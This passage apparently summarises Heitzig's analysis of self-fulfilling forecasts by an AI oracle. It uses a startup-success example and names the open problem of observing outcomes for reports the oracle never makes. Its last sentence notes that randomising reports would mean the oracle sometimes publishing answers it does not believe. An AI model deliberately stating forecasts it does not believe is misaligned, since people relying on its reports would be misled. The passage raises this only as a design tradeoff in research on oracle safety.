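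The rule leaves the oracle no choice, but its result depends on the baseline. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all prove correct. If her chance is 40% when the oracle declines to answer, repeated forecasts fall towards 10%, and the reported set excludes 80% and 90%. Heitzig also offers a wider version, which runs from 10% to 90%.

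To apply either version, the oracle must know how people would respond to reports it never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because outcomes can be observed only for the report the oracle actually makes. Random variation in the reports would supply the missing data, but only if the oracle sometimes published answers it did not believe.
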